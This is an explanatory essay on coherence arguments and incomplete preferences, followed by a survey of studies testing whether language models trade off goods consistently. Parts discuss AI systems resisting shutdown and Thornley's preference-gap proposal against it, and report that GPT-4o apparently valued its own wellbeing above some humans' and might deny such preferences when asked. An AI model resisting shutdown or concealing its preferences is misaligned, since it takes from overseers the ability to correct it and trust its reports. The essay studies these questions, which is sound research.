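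The toy theorem involves no uncertainty. Wentworth says that randomness in the effects of actions is easy to add, but that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also doesn't produce probabilities, so it doesn't replace the argument about bets. Wentworth expects the result to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal. If an agent always comes within a small margin of the best reachable value, it can choose inconsistently between two states only if the states have similar values.

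One commenter objected that the theorem assumes most of what the argument was meant to prove, because it starts with values on outcomes instead of deriving them from preferences. The commenter also asked why a superintelligent AI would be in the restricted class of agents with such values. Wentworth answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximised a utility function over distant things. The commenter agreed that long-range planners are more worrying, but thought that having some preferences about a resource and the distant future was very different from optimising them relentlessly.

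A reader of the other post made a related point with the example of a man who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably at every step. He plans far into the future, yet his choices may not maximise any function of his final bank balance. Likewise, an office assistant told to leave every file where it found it behaves like the agent that always stays put. The theorem rules out this assistant having any preference about where the files end up, but following the instruction wastes nothing it was supposed to preserve.

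## Traders that cannot be exploited yet have no single value function

An agent that refuses every trade can't lose anything by trading, even around a loop. But its behaviour fits every price list equally well, so an observer can't tell how many apples the agent thinks an orange is worth, or whether it has any such rate.

Less stubborn agents can also lack a single exchange rate. Suppose an agent gives up a mushroom only for at least 2 peppers, and a pepper only for at least 3 mushrooms. Nobody can profit by trading back and forth with it, but its trades are consistent with any price list that values a mushroom at between a third of a pepper and 2 peppers, just as a currency dealer's spread is consistent with many exchange rates.

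The argument therefore also needs the premise that, for any two goods, there is a rate at which the agent would trade in either direction. If such an agent gains from a loop of trades, it loses from the same loop in reverse. So if it loses on no loop, the product of the rates around every loop must be one, and a price list exists by the theorem about fixed rates. When rates change with holdings, the premise applies to small trades at each set of holdings.

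A competent agent has some reason to satisfy this premise, because refusing trades can be wasteful too. The agent above would refuse to trade a mushroom for 1 pepper, and would also refuse to trade a pepper for 2 mushrooms. Accepting both trades would leave it with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. The alignment researcher Nate Soares agrees that immunity to money pumps doesn't imply a utility function, and also requires that an agent not pass up guaranteed gains.

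An agent that won't rank two options may be indifferent between them, or its preferences may be incomplete. Slightly improving one option shows which is the case. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes containing $3 each will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown, and who probably still can't choose if the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap.

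### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth represents incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose two members score three options as A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2) and A+ = (3, 1), with the first member's score listed first. Each member accepts any change that doesn't lower their own score.

| Proposed change | First member's score | Second member's score | Outcome |
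|---|---|---|---|
| A to A+ | 2 to 3 | stays at 1 | Accepted |
| A to B | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | First member vetoes |
| B to A | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Second member vetoes |
| B to A+ | 1 to 3 | 2 to 1 | Second member vetoes |
| A+ to A | 3 to 2 | stays at 1 | First member vetoes |
| A+ to B | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | First member vetoes |

If the committee starts with A, it can move to A+ and will then stay there. If it starts with B, it keeps B. Where it ends up depends on where it starts, but no loop of trades can harm it, because neither member's score ever falls.

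No utility function reproduces these choices. If the committee were indifferent between A and B, its preference for A+ over A would make it prefer A+ to B as well, but it refuses to trade B for A+. Some functions do increase with every trade the committee accepts. One is the sum of the scores, which is 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for A+. Another is the first score plus ten times the second, which is 12 for A, 21 for B and 13 for A+. But maximizing the first function would mean trading B for A+, maximizing the second would mean trading A for B, and the committee refuses both trades.

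Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. One member is enough if the agent ranks all the options. A critic asked what the committee would do if it had neither A nor B and had to pick one. Wentworth replied that its preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on how the committee works internally.

Wentworth's main example is a market, where each participant can refuse a trade. Suppose Alice's utility is the square of her peppers times her mushrooms, and Bob's is his peppers times the square of his mushrooms. Together they own 100 of each. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about half a pepper in their market, and if Bob does, it is worth about 2 peppers. An outsider who offers 1 pepper for a mushroom will find a seller only in the first case. The market's total holdings are the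 same in both cases, so its behaviour also depends on a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth.

### The improvement that the committee misses

Suppose the committee has A, and someone offers to exchange A for B and then B for A+. The first member vetoes exchanging A for B, and the second member would veto exchanging B for A+. Together, the two exchanges would raise the first member's score from 2 to 3 and leave the second member's unchanged. If nobody offers to exchange A for A+ directly, the committee misses a sure improvement.

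Soares makes the same objection about markets. Suppose one offer takes 1 pepper from Alice and gives Bob 2 mushrooms, while another gives Alice 3 peppers and takes 2 mushrooms from Bob. Each offer harms someone, so the market refuses both. Accepting both would give Alice 2 more peppers and leave Bob with the same number of mushrooms. Alice could then give Bob one pepper. Soares expects sufficiently capable participants to find such arrangements.

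Alice and Bob may not need to pay each other. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two offers arrives. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

Soares also suggests that a market may have preferences over who gets what, instead of over total holdings. This accounts for the hidden variable, because the market's holdings then differ depending on whether Alice or Bob owns nearly everything. But it doesn't remove the vetoes, since the market still refuses the offers of peppers and mushrooms, which already specify who gains and who loses. Soares's reply works only if the participants also make agreements.

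Wentworth came to accept this point. With David Lorell, he then argued that members with vetoes would do better to bind themselves to a common policy, and that doing so would complete the committee's preferences. They could, for example, agree to maximise a weighted sum of their scores. If the first member's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the values are:

- A: 1 + w
- B: 2 − w
- A+: 1 + 2w

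The committee now ranks every pair of options. A+ comes first if w is above one third, and B if w is below it. Either way, one member may have to accept a loss on one trade in return for expected gains on others.

The members' preferences don't determine w. Doubling all of one member's scores leaves that member's preferences unchanged but has the same effect as doubling their weight. Soares concludes that the members also need some shared idea of what is fair.

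Wentworth still doubts that such agreements arise everywhere. Organs that compete for the body's energy can't draw up contracts, and participants in real markets often fail to. Soares accepts that many existing systems avoid money pumps but miss sure gains. He and Wentworth disagree about how much we can learn about advanced AI from such systems.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley considers an agent that may choose either option when it has a gap between them, instead of keeping what it has. Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Let A− = (1.5, 1), which is worse than A but neither better nor worse than B. The agent might exchange A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with.

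Thornley's Caprice Rule prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent therefore keeps B when someone offers A−. It doesn't prefer A− to B, so keeping B doesn't go against its preferences.

The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if the rule excluded Y for being worse than X, and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would have taken X.

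Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences and is not about losses. Theorems about bets with a sure loss constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky cited, concerns needless losses, but it also assumes complete preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a money pump against incomplete preferences, but an agent can avoid it by following the Caprice Rule.

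Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea into a rule for choosing whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would, and may follow any of the rest. If it has A and knows that accepting B will let it choose between B and A+, it will accept B and then either keep it or switch to A+. It therefore avoids missed gains as well as losses. Petersen proves this for choices with known outcomes and extends it to uncertain ones.

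Without that foresight, the agent might keep A and later regret it. But an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so completing the preferences wouldn't prevent it.

### Do the gaps survive?

Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to an agent that keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference. Thornley and Petersen's agent is willing to choose either option in that case. Their results therefore contradict the strong claim that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid missing sure gains, but not the weaker claim that a vetoing committee misses them.

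Researchers still disagree about whether an agent that follows these rules eventually behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option. Petersen argues that following a plan adds no preferences if the agent knew all the options from the start. If unforeseen options appear, the agent may have to favour one option over another even though it can't rank the two. Even then, it can still choose the best option from any group, where a group contains options that the agent can rank against each other but not against the rest.

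Wentworth replied that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen answered that choosing B from A, A+ and B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A+, because the agent might choose A+ if it faced the same choice again.

When the choice is repeated from the start, the agent picks B over A+ in some runs and A+ over B in others. Its choice also varies when it is offered only A and B. A utility function would therefore have to give all three options the same value, yet the agent always chooses A+ over A. No single function fits all the runs, which supports Petersen and Thornley. But the other side is right that a function that puts B first may fit everything the agent does in one run, and someone who has to live with the agent may see only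 one run.

Thornley accepts that the problem isn't fully solved. An agent that faces a wide enough variety of choices may come to behave as if its preferences were complete, and it may fill the gaps in them even though nothing forces it to.

This matters because Thornley wants to use gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Suppose an AI can earn $1 or $2 before a late shutdown, and prefers $2. If its preferences are complete, it can't be indifferent between an early shutdown and each of these outcomes, so in at least one case it prefers one shutdown time to the other. Thornley therefore proposes training it to have gaps between all outcomes with different shutdown times, while still preferring more money to less when the shutdown time is the same.

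In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Whether that loss is justified depends on how often AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments about catastrophic cases incomplete.

Gaps are also easy to overlook in preference data. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, developers generally align AI systems using comparisons in which people must pick one answer. A person who can't rank two answers has no way to say so, and being forced to choose can make them look less rational than they are.

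### Preferences about histories

Under the Caprice Rule, an agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that has B may trade it for A− if it never had A, but refuses if it gave up A earlier. No ranking of A, A− and B can describe these choices.

Wentworth gives a simpler example of preferences that depend on history. A traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over the two cities alone fits these preferences. If we count each city as two options, depending on where the traveller came from, a utility function can fit them by assigning 1 to New York via Washington and Boston via Philadelphia, and 0 to the other two.

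Taken to its limit, this approach treats each complete history as a separate option. As Shah pointed out, some utility function then fits any behaviour, even the vetoing committee's. The loop condition no longer rules anything out, because a history only gets longer, so no series of trades can return an agent to an earlier one.

Thornley illustrates how this weakens the argument with an agent that pays to swap ice-cream flavours in a circle. If the agent cares about flavours, we might expect a more capable version to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it has no reason to change. We can't predict whether it will stop until we specify what its preferences are about.

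Describing options by time can still rule out some behaviour. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. They keep returning to the same two shirts, but they wear the colour they prefer each day. Now suppose the same person holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and pays to exchange it for a ticket for a yellow shirt that day, then a green one, then the original red one. They end up with the same ticket and less money. If the options are shirt colours on particular days, the first pattern fits a utility function and the second doesn't.

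### Does avoiding exploitation predict expected-utility maximisation?

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that we should expect AI systems with human-level abilities to behave as if they maximised expected utility, because they would otherwise be exploitable. He finds that all three premises fail, although weaker versions may survive.

The first premise is that an agent is exploitable if it violates any condition for expected utility. Bales objects that nobody has shown this for continuity, which rules out treating some outcomes as infinitely more important than others. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of disaster. This may seem unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the payment reduces the risk. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for complete preferences works when the aim is to model an AI's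 behaviour, but he doesn't defend this view in detail.

The second premise is that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Successful organisations often are, at least in theory. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. An inconsistency does little harm unless someone is able and willing to exploit it, and removing it doesn't protect an agent from fraud or threats. Consistency also takes computation that an AI could use elsewhere. And if an AI with circular preferences designed a successor with consistent ones, the successor would sometimes pay for changes that the original considered harmful.

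The third premise is that we learn something useful about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Bales argues that we learn nothing unless we also know something about its utility function. For example, a trading program might make the most profitable trade unless that trade is illegal, in which case it makes no trade. It maximises a utility function that rewards following this rule, but anyone who predicted that it would maximise profit would be wrong.

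Bales thinks a weaker prediction may still be reasonable. Developers and competition may push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often face and where others could exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that an AI would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, could change its own preferences, and faced likely losses large enough to make it want to.

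AI Impacts also suggests that if an agent indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls reformed its preferences, it would be more likely to settle on a single rate, such as 12, than to start valuing some exact sequence of purchases. This would make it more consistent and probably more effective at pursuing what it already wanted. The strength of the pressure to reform is unknown, and it may be too weak to matter.

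Even a consistent AI's behaviour depends on what it values. Thorstad makes this point about the common argument that an AI will resist shutdown because staying active helps it achieve almost any goal. An AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying active can serve one while conflicting with another. To predict whether it would resist shutdown, we would need to know its goals and the rates at which it trades them off.

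## Tests of whether language models trade off goods consistently

Researchers can already test some of these claims on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can answer thousands of questions without access to its earlier answers, so researchers can collect far more choices from it than from any shopper. In these experiments, a model "prefers" an outcome if it tends to pick it when asked, whether or not it wants anything.

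### Exchange rates from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models which outcome in each of many pairs they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and were given each pair in both orders because some models favour one letter.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

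P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x is one combined standard deviation better than y, for example, the model should choose it 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the choices.

To get exchange rates, the researchers used outcomes of the form "N units of good X" and fitted a curve to the mean utilities of each good:

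U(N) = a ln N + b

Amounts of two goods are equivalent if the goods' curves give them the same utility. Suppose the curve for lives is ln N + 2.3 in one country and ln N in another. One life in the first country is then worth e^2.3, or about 10, lives in the second. This rate is the same for any number of lives because both curves have the same slope in ln N. If the slopes differed, the rate would change with the amounts. The researchers dropped any good whose curve fitted poorly.

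Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as 10 Christian lives. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers note that it may deny these preferences if asked directly.

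### Could these rates fail a loop test?

Exchange rates calculated from a fitted utility function are always consistent, even if the model's choices were not. Each exchange keeps the fitted utility constant, so any loop of exchanges returns to the starting amount. Mazeika and colleagues also quote every rate relative to a single good, such as Japanese lives, and these rates can't conflict because they give each good a single value.

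Suppose a model had the stamp collector's circular preferences. The fit would still assign one mean to each of the three stamps, and numbers always have a consistent order. The circularity would appear only in choices that the fit predicted badly. Evidence of consistency must therefore come from the choices themselves or from how well the fit predicts them.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a circular preference was below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. Larger models' choices were also easier to predict from the fitted utilities.

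This is good evidence that the larger models rank outcomes in a fairly stable order, but weaker evidence that their exchange rates are consistent. Even a model with erratic exchange rates will correctly rank a kayak against an asteroid strike. A ranking can also be free of loops when the amounts are inconsistent, as in the earlier example of tea, coffee and water, where the dollar values around the loop added up to a loss of nearly $10.

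The same limitation applies to the checks on wording. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. But errors large enough to distort an exchange rate can occur despite a high correlation across very different outcomes. In the example with two countries, an error of 0.7 in one country's curve would double or halve the relative value of its citizens' lives.

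### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A harder test compares outcomes that differ only slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned outcomes from the earlier study into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from worst to best. A ladder might run from a severe recession to a very mild one. One language model wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and a second model checked that each step was an improvement. 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

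The researchers then compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements about other matters, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. As the steps improve, a consistent model should choose them over a given statement at least as often as before. Each model produced 3,000 seven-step curves, and a curve passed if it never fell. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the question before answering:

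| GPT-5.4 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The average over all 16 model settings in the study was 59.5%.

A reversal can imply a loop. Suppose a model chooses step 4 over some statement C, and C over step 5, but chooses step 5 over step 4 when it compares them directly. Its preferences then run in a circle, from step 5 to C to step 4 and back to step 5. In direct comparisons, the models recognised the better step 97.3% of the time on average, so the reversals don't come from disagreement about the order of the ladder.

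Not every falling curve contains such a loop. If a model chooses step 4 over C 84% of the time and step 5 over C 77% of the time, it still usually prefers both to C. The fall is also compatible with the random utilities that Mazeika and colleagues assumed. Step 4 could be 1 unit better than C on average, with a combined standard deviation of 1, and step 5 could be 1.1 units better, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Step 5 would then have the higher mean but win less often. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that many of the reversals were larger than this, but the share of curves that failed does not measure the share that contain loops.

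If C is so important that it beats all seven steps, the curve is flat. It still passes because it never falls, but it shows little about how the model trades off the goods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat. Only 58% of its curves had a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share in the study. Reasoning reduced this share for every size of GPT-5.4, including from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from flatter curves.

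The results still count against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale. Mini did better than the larger Standard model whether reasoning was on or off, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. Reasoning didn't help every model either. The pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

### An audit in dollars

The ladders test the order of preferences. Testing exchange rates requires asking for amounts directly and checking whether different routes between the same two goods give the same answer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) did this for flights, apartments and hotels. Some software already asks language models to estimate what a customer would pay, then chooses on the customer's behalf.

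The researchers gave each model a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and asked two kinds of question:

- An item question describes one flight, apartment or hotel room without a price and asks for the most the user would pay.
- A pair question describes two offers with their prices and asks how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent. A negative answer means the second offer must become cheaper.

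Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B, and the listed prices are $300 and $380. Flight A is then worth $100 more to the user than it costs, and B is worth $70 more, so the answer to the pair question should be −$30. Comparing A and B through a third flight, M, should give the same total. For example, if M could cost $20 more and still match A, and B would have to cost $50 less to match M, the sum is again −$30.

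In general, the audit assumes that each item x has a dollar value v(x), and that an offer of x at price p is worth v(x) − p to the user. The answer to a pair question about x at price p and y at price q should then average

[v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p].

Ford and colleagues show that a single function can reproduce all the pair answers if and only if their averages sum to zero around every loop. This is the additive form of the theorem about fixed rates, with dollars in place of logarithms, and the proof is the same.

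The researchers tested this in three ways. A path test compares the answer to a direct question with the sum of the answers along a two-step route. A format test compares the same direct answer with the difference between two item answers, adjusted for the listed prices. An overall test fits one value per item to all the average answers by least squares and measures the remaining error.

Some error would remain even for a perfectly consistent model, because its answers vary from call to call. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated how far each answer was from the average for its question, drew from these deviations at random, and added them to the answers that the fitted values implied. They then fitted new values to this artificial data and measured the error again. They repeated this 2,000 times to test whether the real error was larger than chance would explain.

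The study used 16 pairs of offers with three user descriptions each, which gave 48 comparisons. Each comparison had one direct question and two indirect routes, so there were 96 path tests and 48 format tests. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times each, without seeing its previous answers.

No model passed the overall test. Five of the six failed it for all nine combinations of domain and user description, and Qwen 3.6 failed it for four. The table shows how often the 95% confidence interval for each discrepancy excluded zero, and how often the two question formats clearly favoured opposite offers:

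| Model | Path tests failed | Format tests failed | Preferred offer reversed between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 1 of 48 |

The typical error left by the best-fitting values was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. GPT-5.5's typical error for flights was about $15. Qwen had the largest errors for both flights and hotels, so its low failure rates don't mean it was the most consistent model. Those rates were probably low because its answers varied so much that the tests could detect less.

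Longer routes made the discrepancies larger. In a separate check, the researchers divided four gradual changes in floor area or travel time into progressively smaller steps. With two steps, the average discrepancy between a model's direct answer and the sum of its answers for the steps ranged from 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it ranged from 10.5% to 36.2%. Four routes are too few to establish a general rule, but the answers for the small steps clearly didn't add up to the answer for the whole change.

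Besides a utility function, the audit assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the user, which is the quasilinear case described earlier. A consistent person for whom each dollar becomes more valuable as they spend more could fail the path test, because the second step starts from M at its listed price rather than at the price that made it equal to A. This might matter for hotel rooms, which cost up to $1,000 a night in the audit. It is a less plausible explanation for the results on flights costing a few hundred dollars, where GPT-5.5 failed all 18 format tests.

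The audit does not establish which answers are right either. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues recommend asking people the same questions to see whether the models do worse.

### Portfolios and games

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, and the model had to reply with a single letter. For models with open weights, the researchers measured the strength of a preference from the scores the model assigns to each possible reply before answering, so they didn't have to infer it from repeated choices. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of each answer.

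They described preferences with the utility function

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return and R is the average squared return, which equals μ² plus the variance. The parameter β is a trade-off rate between return and risk. One of their examples offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The second option has 0.07 more expected return and 0.0419 more R, so a model should choose it if its β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the same question can lead to a different portfolio depending on which company's model answers it.

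The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and the models nearly always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. The strength of their preferences was less stable, and could change when an option moved in the list or when the researchers added a third investment worse than the other two. These changes rarely reversed a preference unless the two options were nearly equal. But an exchange rate is the point at which two options are equal, so this instability matters more for exchange rates than for rankings.

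An agent's choices can also deviate from its preferences because it plans badly. In a game where players contribute to protecting a shared resource, a language model that contributes nothing may care only about its own payoff, or it may have failed to look beyond the current round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and planning flaws together. Its statistical model has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, which determine how the player trades these off. It also has parameters for discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier actions and making occasional random choices.

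The method has so many parameters that it could account for inconsistencies by treating them as errors, so the researchers checked its predictions on choices they hadn't used for fitting. A model fitted to one of three games predicted behaviour in the other two with some success, which suggests that the weights capture something stable. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the language models played. An exchange rate estimated from questions may therefore be of little use for predicting what a language model does when its own payoff conflicts with other ends.

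### Why the results differ

The oldest and most favourable of these results comes from a 2023 study by Chen and co-authors, cited by Andrews, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The model's average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, where 1 is perfect, and it did better than people in similar experiments. But each decision involved only two goods, which leaves fewer ways for choices to form a loop. Buchanan and Foster's investments also had only two attributes, return and risk, which may help explain why choices between them were almost perfectly transitive.

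Andrews cites later studies that found more problems. In 2025, Chadwick and co-authors showed that some models' preferences were circular enough for money pumps to exploit, and that their probabilities allowed bets with a sure loss. In 2026, Tak and co-authors found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but fewer when models did more reasoning. This agrees with the GPT-5.4 results, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent on the ladders.

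Random variation explains some of the apparent inconsistency, especially in studies with only a few answers per question. It can't explain the discrepancies in the dollar audit, which compared averages and allowed for the variation that remained. Collecting more answers to the same questions would make the estimates of those discrepancies more precise but wouldn't remove them.

Wording is a more likely cause there, because the largest and most frequent disagreements were between the two question formats. Pair questions show two prices, which may influence the answer, while item questions show none. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific situations, and found that small changes to a prompt often reversed a model's choice. But some of these changes altered the trade-off as well as the wording. For example,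 a model might sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two, because twice as many people would die. Changing only an irrelevant detail, such as the gender of a name, is a better test of consistency.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model with incomplete preferences could give the same answers, and averaging can't distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference.

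A model's persona can also affect its consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices substantially less consistent. A model that answers one question as a cautious saver and the next as a gambler may produce a loop even if each persona is consistent. The dollar audit kept the user description fixed within each test, so mixing users did not cause the failures it found.

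### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes measuring such inconsistencies automatically and penalising them in training. A developer would generate artificial decisions, collect the model's answers and compute a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other. There are three penalties, which can be illustrated with examples from earlier sections:

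- For probabilities, the penalty is the sure profit that someone betting against the model could make per dollar staked. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 would receive a penalty of 0.15.
- For purchases, it is one minus the cost-efficiency index. The shopper who bought tea, bread and coffee would receive 2/9, or about 0.22.
- For investments under uncertainty, it is based on Echenique and Saito's condition, but ignores comparisons between amounts that are too similar. The investor who bought rain and dry tickets would receive 1/3, because the contradiction disappears only when the test ignores amounts that differ by a third or less of the larger one.

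Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, since a retirement saver and a grocery shopper have no reason to make the same choices. Different descriptions of the same decision should count as one decision, so that training penalises the model if rewording changes its answer. A second AI system could search for decisions that expose inconsistencies. Training of this kind remains a proposal, but some related evidence is encouraging. In a 2025 study that Andrews cites, training a model to forecast real events also made its forecasts more consistent with each other, although consistency wasn't the aim.

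The penalties don't depend on what the model values. Andrews warns that a model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible" even if it satisfied every axiom. A model that spent its whole budget on the first good in every problem would get a perfect score for purchases. A model that consistently exchanged ten American lives for one Japanese life would also receive no penalty, and training could make it apply that rate more reliably.

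Changing the exchange rate itself requires choosing a target. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a risk attitude they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched that target. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. A larger language model simulated the assembly's members using profiles from US census data, so the target may have included that model's biases.
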